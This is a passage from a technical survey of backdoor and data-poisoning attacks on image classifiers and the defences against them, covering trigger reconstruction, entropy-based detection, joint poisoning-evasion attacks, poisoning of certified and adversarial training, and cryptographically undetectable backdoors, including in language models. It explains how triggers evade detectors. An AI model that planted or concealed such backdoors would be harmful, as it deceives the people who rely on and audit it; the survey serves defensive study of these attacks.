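Anti-backdoor learning is weak against backdoors that the network learns slowly. Alex and colleagues found that some poisoned images are harder to learn than clean ones, and that this can depend on the poison rate. Images with a faint pattern of random noise were hard to learn when there were few of them and easy when there were many. In their tests, that attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time against anti-backdoor learning. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, each tested separately, the average success rate was 81% with the defence and 79% without it.

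The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in each attack, while the seven attacks used by Alex and colleagues together poisoned about 8%. The defence seems to work best against attackers who poison far more data than they need to.

### After training: rebuilding the trigger

A person who has only the finished model and some clean images can try to reconstruct the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, a method from 2019, search for a pattern $k$ and a mask $m$ that together make the model assign every image to one class. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which determines how far the pattern replaces the original image there:

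$$x_i'=(1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For each class $c$ in turn, the developer solves

$$\min_{m,k}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(c,x_i',w)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The first term is small when the altered images are classified as $c$, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the mask small. In a model without a backdoor, getting every picture classified as a cat should require a large change to each one. If someone has planted a trigger for "cat", changing a few pixels may be enough. The developer compares the masks for all the classes and flags any class whose mask is much smaller than the median. The reconstructed trigger can then help remove the backdoor, for instance by showing which neurons to delete.

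The method in *Neural Cleanse* assumes that the trigger is small and that the attacker has targeted only a few classes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, cite reports that large triggers evade the method. They also conclude from the results in *Neural Cleanse* that the method stops working on a dataset of celebrity faces once more than 36.9% of the classes have their own triggers.

Whether Neural Cleanse can remove a backdoor depends on more than the trigger's size. Alex and colleagues used GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, to test triggers spread over the whole image. Neural Cleanse reduced the success rates of two such attacks from nearly 100% to zero. On CIFAR-10, it removed one of them but had no effect on the other. Perhaps a network sometimes learns to respond to only a small part of a large trigger, and a small mask can reproduce that part.

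Clean-label poisoning can also defeat the search. Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two related detectors on sets of ten poisoned models. The detectors recognised successful *BadNets* attacks but missed successful attacks using Narcissus, a clean-label method that computes its trigger in advance.

#### Removing idle neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning in 2018 as a way to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. The developer runs clean images through the network and deletes the neurons that respond least, on the assumption that the backdoor relies on neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. The developer keeps deleting neurons until accuracy on a trusted test set has fallen by a chosen amount, then fine-tunes the remaining network. The method suits networks like those in *BadNets*, which have filters specific to the trigger.

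If a network uses the same neurons for the trigger and for ordinary images, deleting idle neurons leaves the backdoor in place. This may have happened when Li and colleagues tried fine-pruning against their ten attacks. The average success rate fell only from 97.7% to 75.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 99.4% to 94.4% over five attacks on GTSRB. Even the *BadNets* attack still succeeded 99.98% of the time on CIFAR-10. Their network was narrow, so it may have had few idle neurons to delete. Fine-pruning also lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned GTSRB network from 97.9% to 90.1%.

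### At inference: predictions that stay too certain

A trigger that works on any image is useful to the attacker, but it also makes the model's predictions unusually consistent. If someone blends a picture of a ship with pictures of dogs, frogs and trucks, the predictions should vary across the blends, but if the ship carries a strong trigger, the model will keep predicting the class the attacker chose.

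STRIP checks for this while the model is in use. It copies each incoming image $N$ times, blends every copy with a different clean image, and gives the results to the model. If $p_{nj}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $j$ for copy $n$, the image's score is the average entropy

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j}p_{nj}\log_2 p_{nj}$$

Entropy measures uncertainty. With ten classes, it is 3.3 bits if the model gives every class the same probability and about 0.1 bits if it gives one class 99%. STRIP rejects an image whose entropy is too low. The developer sets the cut-off using only clean images, for example so that just 1% of them fall below it.

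With that cut-off, Gao and colleagues missed 1.85% of the MNIST digits carrying one trigger and none of those carrying another. They missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. These tests used 100 copies of each image, but ten were enough on GTSRB. With ten copies, checking an image added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 needed for the original prediction.

Making the trigger fainter does not help the attacker much. When Gao and colleagues made it 90% transparent, STRIP still missed only 0.1% of triggered images, and the attack began to fail more often. The small classifier has the same trade-off. If STRIP averages a triggered B input with an ordinary B input, the trigger loses half its strength. With the second feature at 10, the blend is still classified as A, so STRIP detects the trigger. At 5, the blend is classified as B, but a trigger that weak often fails even without blending.

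Attackers can evade STRIP more effectively with a trigger that works only on certain classes of image. Gao and colleagues trained a network to respond to a trigger on seven of CIFAR-10's classes. The trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time on those classes and less than 20% of the time on ships and trucks. Blending can disturb such a trigger by hiding the class features it depends on. Triggered images still scored differently from clean ones, but a developer who had never seen a triggered image would not know where to set the cut-off. Gao and colleagues considered both STRIP and Neural Cleanse ineffective against such attacks.

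### Several attackers, one dataset

Researchers had tested nearly all these defences against one attack at a time, but a dataset collected from the web may contain poison from several attackers working independently. Alex and colleagues put seven attacks into CIFAR-10 at once and six into GTSRB, each with its own target class. Poison made up about 8% of the CIFAR-10 data and 10% of the GTSRB data. The network trained on each dataset learned all its backdoors reasonably well, with only a small loss of clean accuracy.

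The attacks sometimes worked better in combination. A single-pixel trigger on GTSRB succeeded 1% of the time alone and more than 90% of the time alongside the others. Alex and colleagues suspect that another attack, a small patch in the same corner, had made the network sensitive to that area.

None of the six existing defences tested reliably stopped the mixture of attacks. With these defences in place, the attacks' average success rate was 64% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on GTSRB. Spectral signatures did best on CIFAR-10, but three attacks still succeeded almost every time. A method that looked for unusual frequencies in the images stopped the attacks on that dataset, but it discarded so much data that the network did no better than guessing.

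Neural Cleanse has particular difficulty when there are several attackers. Seven of CIFAR-10's ten classes were targets, so if each had an unusually small mask, the median mask would also be small and none of the seven would stand out. On GTSRB only six of 43 classes were targets, so this can't fully explain the failures there.

Many of the failures also occurred when Alex and colleagues tried each attack separately. The table gives the attack success rates they measured after each defence.

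| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Anti-backdoor learning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: small patch | 93% | 89% | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10: single pixel | 67% | 1% | 55% | 58% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10: faint random noise | 100% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10: faint regular pattern | 100% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10: stripes, correct labels | 19% | 23% | 31% | 39% | 40% |
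| CIFAR-10: Narcissus | 76% | 34% | 91% | 82% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10: altered frequencies | 100% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10: average of seven | 79% | 22% | 66% | 81% | 56% |
| GTSRB: average of six | 74% | 51% | 60% | 45% | 10% |

The small patch is one of the oldest triggers, yet it survived all four defences on CIFAR-10, although all four reduced its success rate to 2% or less on GTSRB. The best defence also differed between the two datasets, so a developer could not have used the CIFAR-10 results to pick the best one for GTSRB.

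Alex and colleagues proposed a defence, BaDLoss, that does not assume that networks learn poisoned images either quickly or slowly. The developer adds 250 images known to be clean to the training set and records the loss on every image over 30 passes. The method then measures how far each image's loss curve is from the 50 most similar curves among the known clean images. It discards the 40% of images with the largest distances and trains a new network on the rest. Against the mixed attacks, the average attack success rate after this defence was 8% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on GTSRB.

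Only about 8% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, so at least four fifths of the images BaDLoss discarded were clean. In tests with one attack at a time, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 85% with BaDLoss, compared with 92% without a defence. BaDLoss did much worse than Neural Cleanse on GTSRB in those tests, with an average attack success rate of 33% compared with 10%, although Alex and colleagues describe it as performing comparably well there. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the defence could design poison with ordinary-looking loss curves.

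STRIP was not part of this comparison, but it has an advantage here because it tests each input separately rather than comparing classes. When Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in one network, each for a different class, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the images carrying any of them.

### Image defences by 2025

Abad and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet using four kinds of network and five attacks. Defences that did well on small images often failed on larger ones. PDB kept about 99% clean accuracy on MNIST and held attack success below 10%, but it failed completely on ImageNet. Only Metasift, which selects clean data before training, worked on ImageNet, with attack success of at most about 1% and clean accuracy between 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, it left networks with a clean accuracy of about 12%.

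Spectral signatures did badly in these tests. On CIFAR-100, attacks still succeeded 41% of the time at a poison rate of 0.5% and 95% of the time at 20%. But CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. If all the poison carries one label, it makes up half of that class at a poison rate of 1%, and more at higher rates. The method assumes poison is a minority of its class, so only the 0.5% result tests it fairly. A developer would probably also notice a class that had grown to several times its normal size.

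Anti-backdoor learning instead lost clean accuracy, which fell on CIFAR-100 from 80% with no poison to 18% at a poison rate of 20%. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they admit probably made several look worse than they could be. But a developer who didn't know what the attack looked like would have trouble choosing better ones. In ten repetitions of one experiment, the attack success rate also varied considerably by chance for more than half the defences.

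Developers get little help from the wider literature in choosing a defence. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and that only 58% of the papers covered an attacker who adapts to the defence. About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Adversarial training, which developers may use for other reasons, also changes how well some of these detectors work.

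### Catching one trigger and ruling out all of them

A detector can find a particular trigger, but to declare a model free of backdoors, a developer would have to show that no pattern of any kind makes it misbehave. Developers cannot test every pattern. A patch of three pixels by three can be coloured in about $10^{65}$ ways, and a trigger can take other forms, such as any phrase in a language model's input.

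Neural Cleanse uses gradients to search for triggers instead of trying every pattern, but it looks only for patterns that fit in a small mask and work on every image. When it finds nothing, the model may still have a backdoor with another kind of trigger. Better searches will not find every backdoor, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a dishonest trainer can plant one that no efficient test can detect.

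Finding a trigger does not prove that someone planted it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found patterns that act like triggers in normally trained models, so a developer who rejected every model with such a pattern would reject some that nobody had attacked. The paper also applied activation clustering to sets of clean images, with and without added images carrying these patterns. The scores for the two kinds of set overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the ones with triggers.

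## 2019 to 2022: attacks that combine poisoning with evasion

An attacker who can interfere with training and also choose later inputs can split an attack between the two stages. An early example is Rubinstein and colleagues' study of network monitors, in which chaff (junk traffic) added during training shifted the detector so that it would miss a later flood of traffic. From 2019, researchers examined such joint attacks on deep networks. The access these attacks need matters as much as their success rates, because someone who can replace a whole model has many simpler ways to do harm.

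In the small classifier, the ten error-raising examples that moved the boundary to 0.45 also made evasion easier. A typical B input now has to move only 0.55 to be classified as A, down from 1.0. If an attacker can move inputs by up to 0.5, the poisoning lowers robust accuracy on class B from 84% to 54%. It raises robust accuracy on class A to 97%, but this does not matter to an attacker who only wants B inputs classified as A.

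### Choosing the model and the input together

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, treated poisoning and evasion as two halves of one problem. The attacker has an input $x$ and wants the model to assign it to a class $y'$. To achieve this, the attacker may change the input to $x'$, the model's parameters to $w$, or both:

$$\min_{w,\,x'}\ \ell(y',x',w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad S(w)\le\delta$$

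Here $S(w)$ is the share of other inputs that the altered model classifies differently from the original one. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change to the input hard to see, and the limit $\delta$ keeps the altered model from arousing suspicion on other inputs. Setting $\delta=0$ gives an ordinary evasion attack, and setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives targeted poisoning. If the attacker has to use the same perturbation on every input, the result is a backdoor attack.

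Pang and colleagues alternated between optimizing the input and the model, because the best choice of each depends on the other. They kept the model fixed while moving the input towards the target class by projected gradient steps. To update the model, they retrained it on its original data mixed with copies of the perturbed input labelled as the target class. The process usually converged in fewer than 20 rounds.

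They tested the method on CIFAR-10, on a 20-class subset of ImageNet, on the German traffic signs and on skin-lesion photographs sorted into seven diagnoses. They reported two effects, which they called leverage and amplification.

Leverage means that relaxing one limit slightly makes the other much easier to meet. On the traffic signs, poisoning alone lowered accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. Allowing the input to change by 5% of what evasion alone would need cut the harm to other inputs by almost half, though this was a small reduction in absolute terms. The reduction mattered more on the ImageNet subset, where poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

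Amplification means that the two attacks together succeed within limits under which either one alone would fail. On the skin-lesion images, Pang and colleagues set each limit at a fifth of what a successful single attack would have required. The model's average confidence in the target diagnosis was about 0.25 when they changed only the input, about 0.4 when they changed only the model, and more than 0.8 when they changed both.

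### What the combination adds

The combined result exceeds the sum of the separate results, but this can happen even when neither attack makes the other more effective. The backdoored version of the small classifier labels an input A if its first feature is below $0.034+0.25\,t$, where $t$ is the trigger's strength. Suppose the attacker can use the trigger only at half strength, with $t=2.5$, and move the first feature by only 0.34.

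| Change to the B inputs | Original first feature must be below | B inputs classified as A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 2.7% |
| Shift of 0.34 | 0.37 | 11% |
| Half-strength trigger | 0.66 | 25% |
| Both | 1.00 | 50% |

The effects on the boundary add up, but the success rate rises faster because B inputs are most common around +1, so each further step towards that value catches more of them than the last. A neural network's confidence also rises nonlinearly. The skin-lesion figures compare the joint attack with each single attack, not with two attacks computed separately and then combined, so they don't show how much the joint calculation contributed.

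A test on backdoors gives better evidence. TrojanNN, an existing attack, computes a trigger for the original model and then retrains the model to respond to it. Retraining can change the neurons the attacker designed the trigger for, so Pang and colleagues alternated between updating the trigger and updating the model. On the traffic signs, with a trigger 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent, this raised the attack success rate by 39 percentage points. When they also optimised the attack against Neural Cleanse and STRIP, both detectors became much less effective. A detector that combined the two did only slightly better than STRIP alone.

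Pang and colleagues also tried to clean their poisoned models by adversarial training. On the skin lesion data, ordinary evasion then succeeded less than 40% of the time, even with the largest perturbation they allowed, while the joint attack still succeeded almost 80% of the time with a far smaller one. They call it two orders of magnitude smaller, but the maximum sizes they list, 0.03 and 0.001, differ by a factor of 30. Adversarial training had made the model more resistant to new perturbations without removing the response that the attacker had trained into it. Weng and colleagues found a trade-off between robustness to evasion and robustness to backdoors, so adversarial training may even make some backdoors easier to plant.

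#### The geometric argument

To explain leverage, Pang and colleagues imagined an input at a distance $h$ from a flat boundary. An evader moves the input across the boundary. A poisoner leaves the input in place and makes the boundary bulge out to enclose it, so any other input inside the bulge is misclassified too. A joint attacker moves the input part of the way, by $zh$, so the bulge only has to extend the remaining $(1-z)h$.

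They modelled the bulge as a cap cut from a sphere in $d$ dimensions. A lower cap is also narrower in every direction, so its volume falls much faster than its height. For a cap that is shallow compared with the sphere, the harm to other inputs is roughly proportional to

$$\bigl((1-z)h\bigr)^{(d+1)/2}$$

In 50 dimensions, moving the input a tenth of the way reduces the harm by about 93%. In one dimension the exponent is 1, so the harm falls only in proportion to the distance moved.

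The argument assumes two classes, a flat boundary before the attack, a bulge as sharply curved as the model can produce, and other inputs spread evenly through the small region the bulge covers. Pang and colleagues proved that under these assumptions, moving the input part of the way always reduces the harm to other inputs by a larger percentage than the percentage moved. But the formula does not predict the size of the reduction well. Even the smallest traffic-sign image has more than 2,600 pixel values. With that many dimensions, moving the input 5% of the way should have almost eliminated the harm, whereas the measured reduction was about half. Real images probably vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and a network's boundary need not bulge like a sphere.

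The attacker in these experiments must retrain the model, know all its parameters, persuade the victim to adopt it and later supply the altered input. A malicious supplier of pretrained models could do this, but someone who can only add a few pictures to a dataset could not.

### A backdoor that makes a model look robust

An attacker who combines the two methods can also use poisoning to hide a weakness to evasion. *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvTrojan, a backdoor that works only when an input has both a trigger and an adversarial perturbation. The trigger alone does not change the prediction. Without the trigger, the model resists perturbations about as well as an adversarially trained one, but with the trigger it is as vulnerable to them as an ordinary network.

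To produce this behaviour, the attacker first trains an ordinary network, with no protection against perturbations. The victim's model then learns to classify images without the trigger correctly, whether clean or perturbed. On triggered images, it learns to reproduce the ordinary network's confidence scores for every class. Copying scores is a standard way to transfer a model's abilities, and here it also transfers the ordinary network's vulnerability to perturbations. Liu and colleagues explain that the trigger makes the model rely on features that help with clean images but change easily under a perturbation, as well as on the robust ones.

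Poisoned examples made up 10% to 20% of the training set. The model's accuracy fell almost to zero on MNIST, on a similar set of clothing images and on CIFAR-10 when inputs carried both the trigger and a perturbation. The attacker could compute the perturbation on a separate, ordinary network without querying the victim's model.

The attack was less reliable at making the model give a particular wrong answer. On MNIST, it succeeded 72% of the time when the target was 8, but less than 10% of the time when the target was 0. The paper's claim of success rates near 100% applies to causing any wrong answer.

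The usual checks did poorly. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that changes predictions by itself, which this trigger does not do. It failed to identify most of the infected classes and missed the attack completely on CIFAR-10. STRIP missed more than 30% of the attacks even when the developer accepted false alarms on 10% of clean inputs. Liu and colleagues then modified Neural Cleanse to look for a pattern that makes a model vulnerable to perturbations, as this trigger does. The modified version did not find the trigger either, perhaps because it had to search through possible triggers and perturbations together.

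AdvTrojan better suits an attacker who publishes a finished model or works on the training team than one who can only poison data. Liu and colleagues maintain that poisoning data alone is enough to plant it, but their poisoned labels are lists of confidence scores, and most datasets give each image a single class name. A developer who accepts only class names would lose the information that carries the vulnerability. They also describe the attacker as able to alter the model's parameters slightly during training. The attack also worked with one dishonest participant among eleven in federated learning, where participants train a shared model by sending in updates.

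*Amplification trojan network* (2023) describes a related attack that requires even more access. The attacker adds a second network that leaves clean images almost unchanged but magnifies any adversarial perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. In one test, the added network cut an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy on perturbed images from 86% to 7%. With the added network switched off, the classifier recognised such images correctly.

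### Poison that shrinks a guaranteed radius

In all the attacks described so far, the same person poisons the model and exploits it. Poisoning can also lower a model's general robustness, which makes later evasion attacks easier for anyone.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, aimed their poison at models that come with certificates. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no small perturbation can overturn it. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the guaranteed radius is

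$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\bigr)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the two most common answers and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the answers split 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.32.

Poison designed to raise a model's error did little to models trained for smoothing. When Mehra and colleagues perturbed all the ship pictures in CIFAR-10's training set, a normally trained network recognised fewer than 1% of clean ships, down from 93%, but a network trained on noisy images still recognised 88%. They therefore changed the attacker's goal, replacing the loss in the upper level of the poisoning problem with the average certified radius of the target class. In the lower level, they used the victim's robust training method.

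They worked out the best attack for a simple one-dimensional classifier much like the one used here. The attacker moves class B's training examples away from class A to bring the boundary closer to B. In the small classifier, shifting all 100 B examples up by 0.5 raises their average to 1.5 and moves the boundary to 0.25. Future B inputs still centre on +1, so a typical one is only 0.75 from the boundary. The poisoned examples have correct labels and look like especially clear members of their class.

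The table gives results for ships in CIFAR-10, with no pixel value changed by more than 3% of its full range. MACER trains a model to have a large certified radius, and SmoothAdv applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. A misclassified image counts as having a radius of zero.

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Accuracy on ships, clean data | Accuracy on ships, poisoned data |
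|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 0.52 | 0.06 | 86% | 27% |
| MACER | 0.59 | 0.38 | 84% | 72% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.50 | 0.27 | 79% | 56% |

The first result is the most dramatic but also the easiest to notice, because the model misclassifies most ships even without an evasion attack, which a developer would see by checking accuracy class by class. The attack on MACER did less damage but would be harder to spot. Mehra and colleagues report that it reduced the average radius by more than 30%, though the reduction was about 25% in several tests on MNIST.

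Mehra and colleagues also ran an evasion attack on the smoothed classifiers trained on noisy images. The average perturbation needed to fool the CIFAR-10 model fell from 1.75 to 0.13, which shows that the decision boundary had moved closer to the ships. The certificates remained true, since each one correctly describes the poisoned model, but they guaranteed less robustness. Mehra and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the guarantees meaningless.

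To obtain these results, the attacker had to perturb every training image of a class, or about 10% of CIFAR-10. Mehra and colleagues also tried a smaller attack that altered 500 bird pictures, or 1% of the data, to weaken the model's prediction on one chosen bird picture. Across five such targets, the average radius fell from 0.63 to 0.26. This attacker needs far less access to the training data but has to know the target in advance. Poison designed for one training method also reduced the radius of models trained with the others, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the victim will train.

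### Poisoning adversarial training

Adversarial training restores much of the clean accuracy lost to unlearnable examples. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) found that poisoning can still make adversarially trained models less robust to evasion attacks, while leaving their clean accuracy intact or even improving it.

Their explanation uses inputs with one strong feature and many weak ones. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, the strong feature has an average of $y$ and each of the $d$ weak features has an average of $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. Ordinary training uses all the features, since the weak ones together predict the label well. But an evader who can change each feature by $\varepsilon=2\eta$ can make every weak feature point to the wrong class. Adversarial training prevents this by subtracting $\varepsilon$ from each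 feature's apparent usefulness. The weak features then appear useless, so the model learns to rely on the strong one.

The poisoner moves every feature of every training example by $\varepsilon$ towards its correct label. During adversarial training, a weak feature then appears to have an average strength of

$$(\eta+\varepsilon)-\varepsilon=\eta$$

This is what ordinary training would have worked with on clean data, and Tao and colleagues proved that the best linear model is the same fragile one that ordinary training would produce. Suppose there are 300 weak features with $\eta=0.1$, every feature has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the evader may change each feature by 0.2. Adversarial training then gives a robust accuracy of 99.9% if the training data is clean, but less than 1% if it is poisoned.

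For real images, the attacker computes small perturbations that increase a helper network's confidence in each correct label. The attack worked best when the helper had been adversarially trained against perturbations a quarter as large as the poison. On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues changed pixels by up to 8 steps out of 255 and trained the victim against perturbations of the same size. Poisoning lowered the victim's accuracy under a strong set of evasion attacks from 47.0% to 35.4% but raised its clean accuracy from 82.2% to 88.1%, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would think the poisoned data had improved the model.

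The developer can respond by training against larger perturbations. If the poisoner moves an image by at most $\varepsilon$ and the evader later moves the clean image by at most $\varepsilon$, the two altered images are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. A model that resists changes of $2\varepsilon$ around the poisoned images therefore resists changes of $\varepsilon$ around the clean ones. In practice, training against perturbations of 14 steps instead of 8 raised robust accuracy to 48.6%, slightly above the original figure, and lowered clean accuracy to 80.0%. The developer needs a reason to accept that loss, and finding the right perturbation size takes several expensive training runs.

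This attack needs more of the training data than any other described here. Tao and colleagues perturbed the entire set, as the owner of a dataset might before releasing it to competitors. When they left some images clean, the effect faded quickly. Under a somewhat weaker evasion attack, robust accuracy was 37.6% with every image poisoned, 47.0% with 60% poisoned and 50.6% with 20% poisoned, the same as with no poison. In each mixture they tested, the model was more robust than one trained on that mixture's clean images alone, so a developer who couldn't tell poisoned images from clean ones would do better to keep them all.

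### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest trainer can plant a much stronger backdoor than any of these. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to find a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the classifier approve it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

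Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A black-box test can only send inputs to the model and read its answers, while a white-box test can also examine every parameter.

Their result for black-box tests applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The trainer adds a routine that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible digital signature, and reverses the model's answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find an input on which the original and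 backdoored models differ. Seeing other people's altered inputs does not help anyone create new ones, because each message needs its own signature. However, someone who examined the model's internals might notice the routine.

The white-box theorem covers a simpler kind of model, known as random Fourier features. Its training algorithm draws random vectors $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$, then learns only the weights $w_i$ in

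$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The dishonest trainer draws the vectors from a distribution that looks normal but has a hidden regularity in one secret direction. As a result there is a key $k$ for which every $g_i\cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to an input shifts each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

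$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(u+\tfrac12)\bigr)=-\cos(2\pi u)$$

When every term changes sign, the sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer. The key can be made to change only about $d^{c}$ of an input's $d$ features, for any fixed $c>0$. With 10,000 features and $c=0.25$, that is about ten.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can detect this backdoor, even with the model's full description and its training data. These problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers rely on their difficulty for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The guarantee would no longer hold if someone found an efficient solution. This backdoor is also easier to steal than the signature version. Its key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change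 can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

The theorem implies that if a training method of this kind produces a model that resists small perturbations, a dishonest trainer can produce a second model that no efficient test can distinguish from the first. The second model has an adversarial example close to every input. Measurements of robustness can therefore be misleading, because even the strongest attack available to a tester may not find these examples, which the key-holder can use to change any answer.

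The attacker has to control the training, not only the data. For the white-box backdoor, the trainer can use the client's data and follow the prescribed algorithm exactly, tampering only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoned data alone could produce an equally undetectable backdoor, because methods such as spectral signatures can find traces of poisoning. The theorem is therefore little help in judging what someone could do by uploading altered pictures to the web.

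It also suggests two defenses that don't require the client to detect the backdoor. The client could supply the random numbers used in training and require the trainer to prove it used them correctly, though producing the proof takes much more work than the training itself. The client could also average the model's answers over noisy copies of each input, which removes the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. However, a trainer who knew the amount of noise could design the backdoor around a larger change.

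Further training might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it. A client who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that the training had no effect.

The white-box constructions still work only on networks very unlike those in common use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that they apply only to single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that nobody had tested them on a real architecture. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended white-box undetectability to larger models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical cryptographic method for scrambling programs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026)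 points out that this approach requires even the honest models to contain scrambled circuits, so it does not cover the case of a client who expects an ordinary network.

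## 2020 to 2026: training and detection against both attacks

Developers who expect evasion attacks often use adversarial training, but their training data may also contain a backdoor. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found that adversarial training can make a weak backdoor much stronger, even though we might expect a model that ignores small changes to its inputs to ignore a small trigger too.

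### A weak trigger that became a strong one

Weng and colleagues put a sticker in the bottom right corner of some training images. The sticker was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. All the poisoned images came from the target class and kept their correct labels. Nothing made these images harder to recognise, so an ordinary network was unlikely to learn the trigger. On each dataset the researchers trained two networks of the same design, one normally and one adversarially. Adversarial training used perturbations of up to 8/255 of the full pixel range on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and up to 0.3 of it on MNIST.

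| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The stated poison rate was 5%. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, or half of the target class. On ImageNet the 5% can't be a share of the whole training set, because each of the 1,000 classes makes up only about 0.1% of the data. It is therefore unclear how much poison the ImageNet test used.

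The effect also appeared with a low poison rate or a small trigger. At a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the attack success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. With a single-pixel trigger and the original poison rate, it raised the success rate from 31.1% to 69.8%. Weng and colleagues also found that a training method that gives provable robustness raised the success rate on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%.

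To find the cause, they mapped which pixels most influenced each network's predictions. The adversarially trained network relied more on large, visible features of the kind people use. This fits Tao and colleagues' analysis, in which adversarial training makes weak features look useless. A sticker is then one of the best features left, because it always comes with the same label and is hard to reverse with small changes. Perturbing each pixel by 8 steps does little to weaken a sticker that changes its pixels by 200.

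This explanation doesn't account for every result. One trigger only removed the blue from a small region, and Weng and colleagues class it as a subtle feature rather than a robust one. Adversarial training still raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. In another test, they skipped adversarial training and added layers meant to remove noise from the network's features. The network became no more robust to evasion, but the sticker's success rate rose from 64.1% to 99.6%.

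#### What happened to the backdoor defences

Weng and colleagues then tested spectral signatures and activation clustering, which screen the training data for poison. They measured the share of removed images that were poisoned. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, spectral signatures scored 50.1% at a poison rate of 5%, 10.6% at 1% and 5.2% at 0.5%. At those rates, poison makes up 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class, so the method did about as well as picking images from that class at random, and activation clustering did no better.

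The comparison networks were ordinary ones trained on mislabelled poison, and on them the two methods scored 81.6% and 100% at the 5% rate. These networks differed in both labels and training method, so the correct labels alone may have hidden the poison. Both methods also failed on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 0.5%, with scores of 2.4% and 5.6%.

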